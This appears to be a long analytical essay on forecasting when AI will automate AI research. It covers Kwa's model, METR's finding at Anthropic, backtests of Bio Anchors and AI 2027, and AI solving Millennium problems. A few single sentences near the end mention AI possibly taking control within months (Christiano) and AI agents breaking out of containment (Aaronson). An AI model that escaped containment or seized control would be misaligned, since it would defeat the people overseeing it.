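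| Share of tasks that AI does | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of research if *α* is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.6x |
| 99% | 100x | 2.6x |

The last column uses the middle of Kwa's ranges and holds computing power fixed. Its figures are low because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and speeding up labour a hundredfold does not make experiments run faster.

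### Eight educated guesses

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's part in the returns, *α*/(*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
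| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa calls these "basically educated guesses" taken from other timeline models and from asking around. The simulation draws values from the ranges and runs both equations forward from January 2026. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032 (Kwa's note gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another). By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times as high.

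The date depends much more on *β* and 1/*v* than on the other parameters. A higher *β* delays it because each improvement makes the next one harder, though even a *β* of 0.9 gives a median of 2034. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute if 1/*v* is 1.5, and a 67-fold increase if it is 4.2. Slow automation alone pushes the median to 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6. Labour's part in the returns matters little because labour and computing power both grow fast.

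Automation speeds up research in this model's simulations, but the feedback is too weak to make up for harder problems and the slower growth of staff and computing power after 2029. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, because efficiency grows fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold. If that pace continued, the middle values would give 99% automation in autumn 2031, about a year before Kwa's median.

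Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The agreement among models is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Kwa took many of the parameter ranges from the models that agree.

### Where the requirement went

None of the eight inputs is a requirement for AGI. But *E*, the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, is a requirement, and Kwa derives it from two of the other inputs. Rearranging the second equation gives

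$$\frac{1}{1-f} - 1 = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}$$

The left side is labour uplift minus 1, the quantity whose trend the AI Futures Project extrapolated. If AI can do a quarter of the tasks today, the left side is one third, so *E* must be 3 to the power 1/*v* times present effective compute, a factor of between 5 and 101. If AI can do half the tasks today, *E* equals present effective compute.

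The same rearrangement gives the distance from January 2026 to 99% automation, in orders of magnitude.

| Share automated in January 2026 | 1/*v* = 1.5 | 1/*v* = 2.85 | 1/*v* = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

As with coding uplift, repeated studies can measure both inputs today, which is better than asking an expert how much research remains. For the starting point, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4x at the start of 2026, which corresponds to an automated share of 29%. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The February model's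 middle values imply a speed-up of about 1.8x by July, which is not far from Kwa's estimate.

Nobody can measure the upper part of the curve yet. Kwa chose the S-shape because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 100%, and because it seems natural that each advance automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. If the last tenth of research consists of the rare ideas that Benson-Tilsen has in mind, automation could stall at 90% and labour would never speed up more than tenfold. Studies of the first half of the tasks can't rule this out.

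### What METR found at Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR tried to measure from inside a company how much AI speeds up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

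The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR summarizes this as roughly a doubling in the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. As Lorica notes, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

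Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider who wanted to use the finding in a model would need these data to estimate *β*, *v* and the returns to labour. Readers therefore have METR's judgement that the loop is working but can't calculate its strength.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. Her reasoning has three steps:

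1. Training compute hasn't sped up, so software has to provide all the acceleration. If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, for example, efficiency must improve 2.9 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Researchers also depend on computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, *α* is one half, and labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
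3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She settles on about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, though self-reports like these have the biases described earlier.

Her estimate doesn't fit easily with Kwa's inputs. In the February model, a 10x uplift means AI does 90% of the work, which would happen at the beginning of 2029 with the middle values and a constant pace. The uplift needed to make software improve 2.5 times as fast also depends heavily on *α*. Labour has to speed up 6-fold if *α* is 0.5, 14-fold if it is 0.35 (the top of Kwa's range) and almost 80-fold if it is 0.21. An 80-fold uplift is hard to believe when staff report 12x. Either labour counts for more than Kwa assumed, or something other than AI caused much of the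 acceleration.

The second possibility fits nostalgebraist's preferred explanation, a late gain from reasoning training. Nostalgebraist supports this explanation by pointing out that progress in the industry's best models hasn't sped up twice. If this explanation is right, the feedback could still be weak.

Even so, a forecaster who takes this view has to change something in the model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that the same research effort now brings more progress than people thought.

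### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out its conditions. Models must improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The doubling can count toward the threshold whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

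Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had done so, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies file before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that it was uncertain but didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold.

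A safety rule has good reason to work this way, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old, and precautions taken only after that measurement will come too late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had missed such an acceleration before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, when Anthropic's public estimate was still below a doubling. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of that estimate implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

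For a forecaster, though, the announcement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Someone who shortens a timeline because Anthropic "met its threshold" is adopting Anthropic's forecast, and shouldn't also count it as an observation alongside METR's 1.9. If Anthropic later cites outside timelines shortened this way to support its own expectations, its argument will be circular.

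### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Other people with much the same evidence haven't changed their forecasts as much as the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a late November episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will automate all of AI research in 2027. Comparing 2040 with 2027 exaggerates their disagreement, since automating AI research is probably a much narrower milestone than the full automation Erdil has in mind.

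Erdil traces the disagreement mainly to the software-only singularity. This is the idea that AI could keep improving AI many times over with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years.

Kwa's equations show what this depends on. Hold *L* and *C* fixed and suppose AI already does most of the tasks. The speed-up of labour is then roughly proportional to *S* to the power *v*, so

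$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \;\propto\; S^{\,\alpha v-\beta}$$

Each software improvement makes the next one come faster if *αv* is larger than *β*, but if it is smaller, growth slows down until somebody adds more chips or people. The largest *αv* in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest *β* is 0.3, so the February model can't produce a software-only singularity. Kwa left out that possibility to be conservative.

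An AI that could do every research task would supply labour in proportion to *S*, so the exponent would become *α* − *β*. With Cotra's *α* of 0.5, software that is ten times as efficient improves 1.6 times as fast if *β* is 0.3, but only 0.63 times as fast if *β* is 0.7. Kokotajlo needs something like the first case and Erdil expects something like the second, so they disagree about *β*, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, relative to the returns to research labour.

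METR's doubling is consistent with both cases. It measures how much faster progress is with today's AI, while the exponent describes how that speed will change as software improves by several more orders of magnitude. After reading the assessment, Davidson thought full automation of AI research was closer than he had believed, but he became only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottlenecks, but not the weaker ones that would slow research down later, which Davidson had always found the most plausible.

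In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites the same assessment but draws a bolder conclusion than Erdil, expecting AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Many specialists were also surprised. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

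### Forecasts that change the date

Kwa's model takes the path of computing power over time as an input, which the modeller chooses. In reality, that path depends partly on forecasts. A company orders more chips if it expects AI to become very valuable soon, and the extra chips then make that AI arrive sooner.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, so the commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow enormously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as having AI take over the improvement of AI. In the same filing that announces the acceleration threshold, Anthropic offers investors about 801 million new shares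 at an estimated $70 to $78 each. If the sale goes ahead at that price, it will raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, and investors who believe the forecast will be helping to fund the work needed to make it come true.

A forecaster can allow for this loop without reasoning in a circle. Suppose AGI will take eight years plus a quarter of the time investors expect it to take, because investors spend more when they expect it sooner. If they expect 20 years, it will take 13. If they then revise their expectation to 13, it will take 11.3, and further revisions settle at 10.7 years, the only forecast that remains correct once investors believe it. The forecaster calculates this figure from the eight years and the quarter, which are claims about technology and spending. Evidence would be useless only if AGI always took exactly as long as investors expected, because then every forecast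 would come true.

The feedback loop can also slow progress. If AI disappointed investors and growth in computing power fell from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow at most 7.5-fold a year instead of 13-fold. Growing by 5.7 orders of magnitude would then take at least 6.5 years instead of 5.1, and longer if researchers had too few chips for their experiments.

An alarming forecast may also delay AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take control within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. If governments or companies acted on that warning, the predicted period would pass without a takeover, even if Christiano had been right about where AI was heading.

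## Testing the models

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test a timeline forecast against the date AGI arrives, because no AGI forecast has resolved. AGI will also arrive only once. Suppose it arrives in 2030, and one forecaster had given it a 25% chance by then while another had given 8%. The first forecaster did better, having given the outcome about three times the probability, but one event can't show whether the things that forecaster rates at 25% happen a quarter of the time.

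Until AGI arrives, a forecast can fail only by putting it too early. Moravec's predicted period of 2010 to 2020 has passed, while a forecast of 2060 can't fail until either AGI or 2060 arrives. Judging forecasters by their failures so far will therefore make them look too optimistic, whether or not they are.

Metaculus users have done well on questions that have resolved, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short, well-specified questions carries over to AGI. There is no evidence about whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to practised forecasters, who know how to assign probabilities.

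Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust various signals are. They give the highest rating to growth in computing power, to investment, and to the general shift towards earlier dates, and the lowest to forecasts of a specific year. This roughly fits the common equation, since people can measure computing power and investment, whereas a specific year also depends on the requirement. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates is harder to accept. It is meant to reflect independence as well as consistency, yet Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can give them the same errors.

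### Ninety-five past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding about experts.

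However, the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction. They counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts and the other 33 as non-experts. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a layperson who relied on an expert's opinion counted as an expert. Moravec and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error.

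Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people working on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists choose to work on it. The table can't show which group was right.

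Grace's correction doesn't affect Armstrong's other finding, that every group except the last tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years away. Like Platt's Law, this pattern supports the suspicion that forecasters start from a date. But most of these predictions were informal, so they can't show whether explicit models succeed in correcting that habit.

### Backtests

A backtest runs a forecasting method on data from an earlier date and compares its forecast with what happened. Bio Anchors allows a slightly better test, because Cotra published her forecast in 2020 and couldn't have fitted it to later events. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander checks her forecast against a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Most of Crox's comparison also applies to Cotra's model.

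| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for companies training their models for longer.

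Alexander attributes the error about algorithms to task difficulty. Cotra based her figure on image classification, where researchers had already found most of the easy savings. Later research suggested that efficiency can improve ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and frontier AI is a hard task. Cotra had instead adjusted her figure toward slower improvement.

The result shows that the predicted growth rate was wrong, but it provides very little evidence about how much computation AGI requires. Someone who thought AGI needed 10^30 operations and someone who thought it needed 10^36 could both have predicted 3.6-fold growth, and both would have been wrong by the same amount.

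Alexander reports that with Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030, which matches current opinion. That date can easily mislead, because Crox changed the requirement as well as the rate. He judged that AI systems in late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he found hard to support with data. He combined this with Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to get from a small share of the tasks to all of them. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000.

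| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the average of this central scenario, a faster one and a slower one. Measured growth alone brings the date forward by less than six years, while the lower requirement alone brings it forward by eight. A good part of the agreement with current opinion therefore comes from the lower requirement, a judgement Crox made in 2025, when opinion had already moved to around 2030.

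Alexander finds the history of Bio Anchors encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have made it look prescient. He is right that Cotra's framework made the error easy to find. But AGI hasn't arrived, so he judges her date of about 2050 against newer forecasts. If those forecasts are too early, the corrected model is wrong too.

The years since 2020 offer a little evidence about the requirement, because companies have passed some of the lower candidates without building AGI. Suppose the largest training runs now use 10^26 operations. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, such a run is worth about 7 × 10^28 operations with the methods of 2020. If they have improved sixfold a year, it is worth about 5 × 10^30. Cotra's estimate for a brain-sized network trained on short tasks was 10^30 operations, and she gave it a weight of 20%. Companies have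 passed that point only if the faster rate is right, in which case a forecaster should move some of the 20% to higher requirements. The test therefore depends on how well researchers have measured algorithmic progress.

A forecast can also pass a backtest because people planned around it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip grows at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Cotra forecast spending impressively well, but companies that believe in scaling may base their spending partly on such forecasts.

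Models in which AI speeds up its own development are much harder to backtest. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa wanted to run his model on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. If AI does 5% of the tasks, for example, the same human labour gets about 5% more done. With the middle values of his inputs, this speeds up research by only about 1%, which nobody could detect when estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from twofold to tenfold or more. The old data would therefore fit a model with a strong feedback loop as well as a model with none. Researchers can test such models only against new data. METR's November finding, for example, contradicted the AI Futures Project's August model within three months.

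### Checking a scenario as it unfolds

Forecasters can also predict what should happen on the way to AGI and check those predictions as their dates pass. *AI 2027* contains many such predictions about benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and politics. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast.

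For example, *AI 2027* had a leading company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was valued at that much in October, about six months after publication, so by this measure events moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

Other predictions did better or worse:

- *AI 2027* expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%, so reality covered about a fifth of the expected gain.
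- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- Computing power grew more or less on schedule, though the forecasters doubted that any company had trained a model with much more computation than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
- The speed-up that AI gives to software research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start.
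- The leading American companies were at most two months apart, instead of the three to nine months in the story.

Other forecasters made a similar pair of errors about 2025. Epoch AI analysed an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict the year's AI progress. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Whether AI appeared to be ahead of or behind schedule therefore depended on which measure was used.

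Benchmark scores are also easy to influence. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. If a company trains a model for a particular test, a forecaster can predict the score correctly and still be wrong about the model's underlying ability.

In February 2026 the forecasters' overall figure was 65%, but it depended on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred to average within each category first because they were most uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power would bring. This method gave between 58% and 66%.

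One grade depended on whether an error in a published graph was corrected. METR's time horizons, measured at 80% reliability, were growing at 104% of the pace of a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at 66% of the pace of the incorrect curve the team had published.

The forecasters graded the scenario again in August and found that real events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had removed old predictions, including the badly wrong ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that AI had caught up.

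By August the scenario's largest error was its prediction that AI would become much more prominent among the public's concerns. The survey the forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no change. AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked another measure. A commenter replied that the survey deserved more trust than their impression, because the forecasters mostly meet people who already care about AI. The scenario was also wrong about China, whose government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as far as the forecasters knew, and about how well the leading company would have secured its systems.

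To turn a pace into a date, the forecasters stretch the rest of the story. If the scenario reaches an event *m* months after publication and reality runs at a pace *p*, then

$$\text{wait from publication} = \frac{m}{p}$$

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In its scenario, coding is fully automated 21 months later, around the start of 2027, and superintelligence arrives 33 months after publication, at the end of that year.

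| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In February the forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo thought 75% was the best single figure. He noticed that the resulting date was close to those from his other methods, and brought his forecast for the Automated Coder forward by one month.

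This kind of grading tests how fast the scenario's predictions are coming true, but it keeps the scenario's assumption about how much progress is needed. The scenario assumes that companies will have automated coding after 21 months of progress at its own pace. If that takes 42 such months, every prediction so far could have come true on time and the milestone would still arrive late. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would come in December 2029 instead of August 2027. Nothing the forecasters measured in 2025 or 2026 distinguishes between 21 and 42 months. The scenario's timeline was also close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so a version adjusted for slower progress still relies on his earlier judgement about how much was left.

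Predictions about what AI can do shortly before the milestone would test the estimate of remaining research as well as the speed of progress. If the scenario has AI doing most of an engineer's work six months before it can replace the engineer, a long delay between the two would show that the estimate was too low. The forecasters listed some checks for the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% reliability, and a 1.9-fold speed-up of AI software research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, has already passed the first. The speed-up is a better test of the estimate of remaining research, because it measures how much of the research AI is doing.

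### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a forecast depends on. The modeller changes one input, leaves the others alone and records how far the date moves. For a distance of *D* orders of magnitude and a rate of *r* orders a year, small changes in each shift the date by approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\Delta D}{r} - \frac{D}{r^2}\,\Delta r$$

If twelve orders of magnitude remain and the rate is 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, raising the rate by 0.1 brings the date forward by 3.9 years, compared with about eight months if only two remain.

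An input matters if the date is sensitive to it and the modeller is also unsure of its value, so the result of a sensitivity analysis depends on the range tested for each input. Cotra, for example, thought that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. If computing power grows 2.8-fold a year and AGI is twelve orders of magnitude away, the wait is about 20 years with a two-year halving time and about 22 with a three-year one. An analyst who tested only that range would have concluded that the rate of algorithmic progress hardly mattered. But Epoch AI measured a threefold yearly improvement, a halving time of under eight months, which reduces the wait to 13 years.

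Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and published a tool that let readers change them. Alexander notes that her model still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median. He thinks a formal analysis with a probability distribution for each rate might have caught the problem. It could have done so only if the distribution for algorithms had been wide enough to include a value far outside Cotra's own range.

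Trying other people's inputs in a model is a harsher test than trying the modeller's own alternatives. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Bio Anchors. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

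| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending on that run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

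The model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The table below gives the chance that enough computing power for transformative AI will be affordable by each date. The last two columns use the ends of a 90% confidence interval for the superforecasters' medians.

| By | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' medians | Their most aggressive inputs | Their most conservative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
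| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |

Slower growth in spending explains more of the change than any other input, followed by the slower fall in prices. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but they were answering a question about image classifiers. Their price forecasts aren't quite comparable to Cotra's either, because they predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get.

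Nobody in the tournament forecast the requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution. The forty-year gap between the two medians therefore comes entirely from the rate and the starting point. Hadshar points out that if the true requirement is low, even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with a very early date.

Some of these inputs soon proved wrong. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that a company had already spent more on one training run than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Computation had also become cheaper than either they or Cotra had predicted. The superforecasters made these errors even though they were predicting only two years ahead and did so two years after Cotra's report, so practice at forecasting other things didn't prevent them.

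The tournament also shows that a model can have little effect on its users' forecasts. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. The two milestones differ, since the direct question defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year. But the definitions don't explain every inconsistency. The same people gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, though it must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070.

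The superforecasters could keep both 3.75% and their forecasts of prices and spending only if they believed that AGI needs far more computation than Cotra thought, or that something other than computation will delay it. Hadshar thinks they probably wouldn't accept the model's assumptions. The charge of circularity depends on whether they had a reason for a higher requirement or simply found an early date implausible, and the exercise doesn't show which.

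### Rebuilding a model

In weather forecasting and economics, many groups build models of the same thing and compare them, but few groups do this in AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues found that outsiders had not systematically reproduced the influential models, checked them for coding errors, or tested them with other assumptions. Bio Anchors received thoughtful criticism, but nobody developed a rival research programme around it.

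The few attempts to test these models suggest that testing is useful. For example, titotal found the bug in the code behind *AI 2027*. Rerunning a program can reveal mistakes of that kind, but a program that works as its author intended can still represent the world badly.

Kwa built a much smaller version of the AI Futures Model, which leaves out time horizons, research taste and the possibility of complete automation. He concluded that the larger model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification, which means that the forecast doesn't depend on an obscure part of a complicated program. The result is weaker evidence about the date, because an estimate of the research required can stay the same simply by being copied from the larger model.

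A stricter version would give several teams the definition of the milestone and the raw data, but none of the original estimates, and have them fix their inputs in advance, as suggested earlier for the three anchors. If the teams agreed about the rate but disagreed widely about the requirement, that would show that the data settle only the rate. If they also agreed about the requirement, the data might constrain it too, provided the teams hadn't all read the same forecasts beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend that funders pay for such independent work and keep it separate from the organisations whose future it predicts.

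### Problems with a clear end

Open problems in mathematics can be used to test how well experts estimate the amount of research left before a goal is reached. People disagree about what would count as AGI, but nobody disputes what counts as solving a mathematical problem, because other people or a computer can check the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and six were still open at the start of 2026. According to Sarma and colleagues, a 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81%, and another quarter gave 30%.

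Within about a year, OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model proved that a solution can break down in finite time under an outside force (Guillen 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). By December, AI had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six Millennium problems that had been open (Braverman 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*).

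Both groups of experts had put most of the probability on later years. An 81% chance spread evenly over fifteen years gives the first year about 5%, and a 30% chance gives it about 2%. The more confident experts did better, but an early solution would have surprised them too.

Expectations were cautious even in 2026. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time, and whether AI could ever solve a Millennium problem was still under discussion. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer.

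Past rates would have been no better as a guide. Davidson put the chance that mathematicians settle a given notable conjecture at about 1 in 170 a year. If six problems each had that chance, independently, two or more would be settled in the same year about once in 2,000 years. That rate described people working without AI, and it stopped applying when AI began to do the work. A forecast of AGI based on how long people have already worked on it has the same weakness.

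Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that many people avoid drawing any conclusion from such results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now dismiss each achievement and name a harder one as the real test. In mathematics, people at least can't change the problem after somebody has solved it, though they can still change what they think a solution would prove.

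Even when a research goal is precisely defined, it can be hard to judge how far away it is, as the argument over P versus NP illustrates. This Millennium problem is whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve, and most experts believe the answer is no. Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Aaronson wrote soon afterwards that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that a proof for P versus NP was not far away. Lance Fortnow, another specialist in the field, disagreed in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026). He saw no good approach to the problem and kept to his old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

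Aaronson and Fortnow agree about the likely answer, what would count as a proof and which results have appeared, but disagree about how much work is left. Aaronson considers how quickly neighbouring problems are being solved, while Fortnow looks for a route to solving this one and can't find it. Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed about AGI in much the same way, so vague definitions can't fully explain why AGI forecasts differ. A better definition would settle what counts as reaching AGI, but people would still have to judge what ideas are missing.

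### From mathematics to AI research

AI's progress in mathematics has already changed some forecasts of AGI. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or possibly only a couple of months. He expects such AI to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He changed his forecast after watching AI improve in fields where a computer can check the answer and asking what that implied for AI research.

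His argument has some force, because parts of AI research are easy to check. A researcher can measure whether a new method lowers the loss or makes a program run faster, and an AI can practise on such tasks just as it does on proofs. The Millennium problems are also a fair test of ability. Mathematicians chose them in 2000 for their importance, so nobody picked them afterwards to suit AI. Most news about AI discoveries is more selective, since companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the failures.

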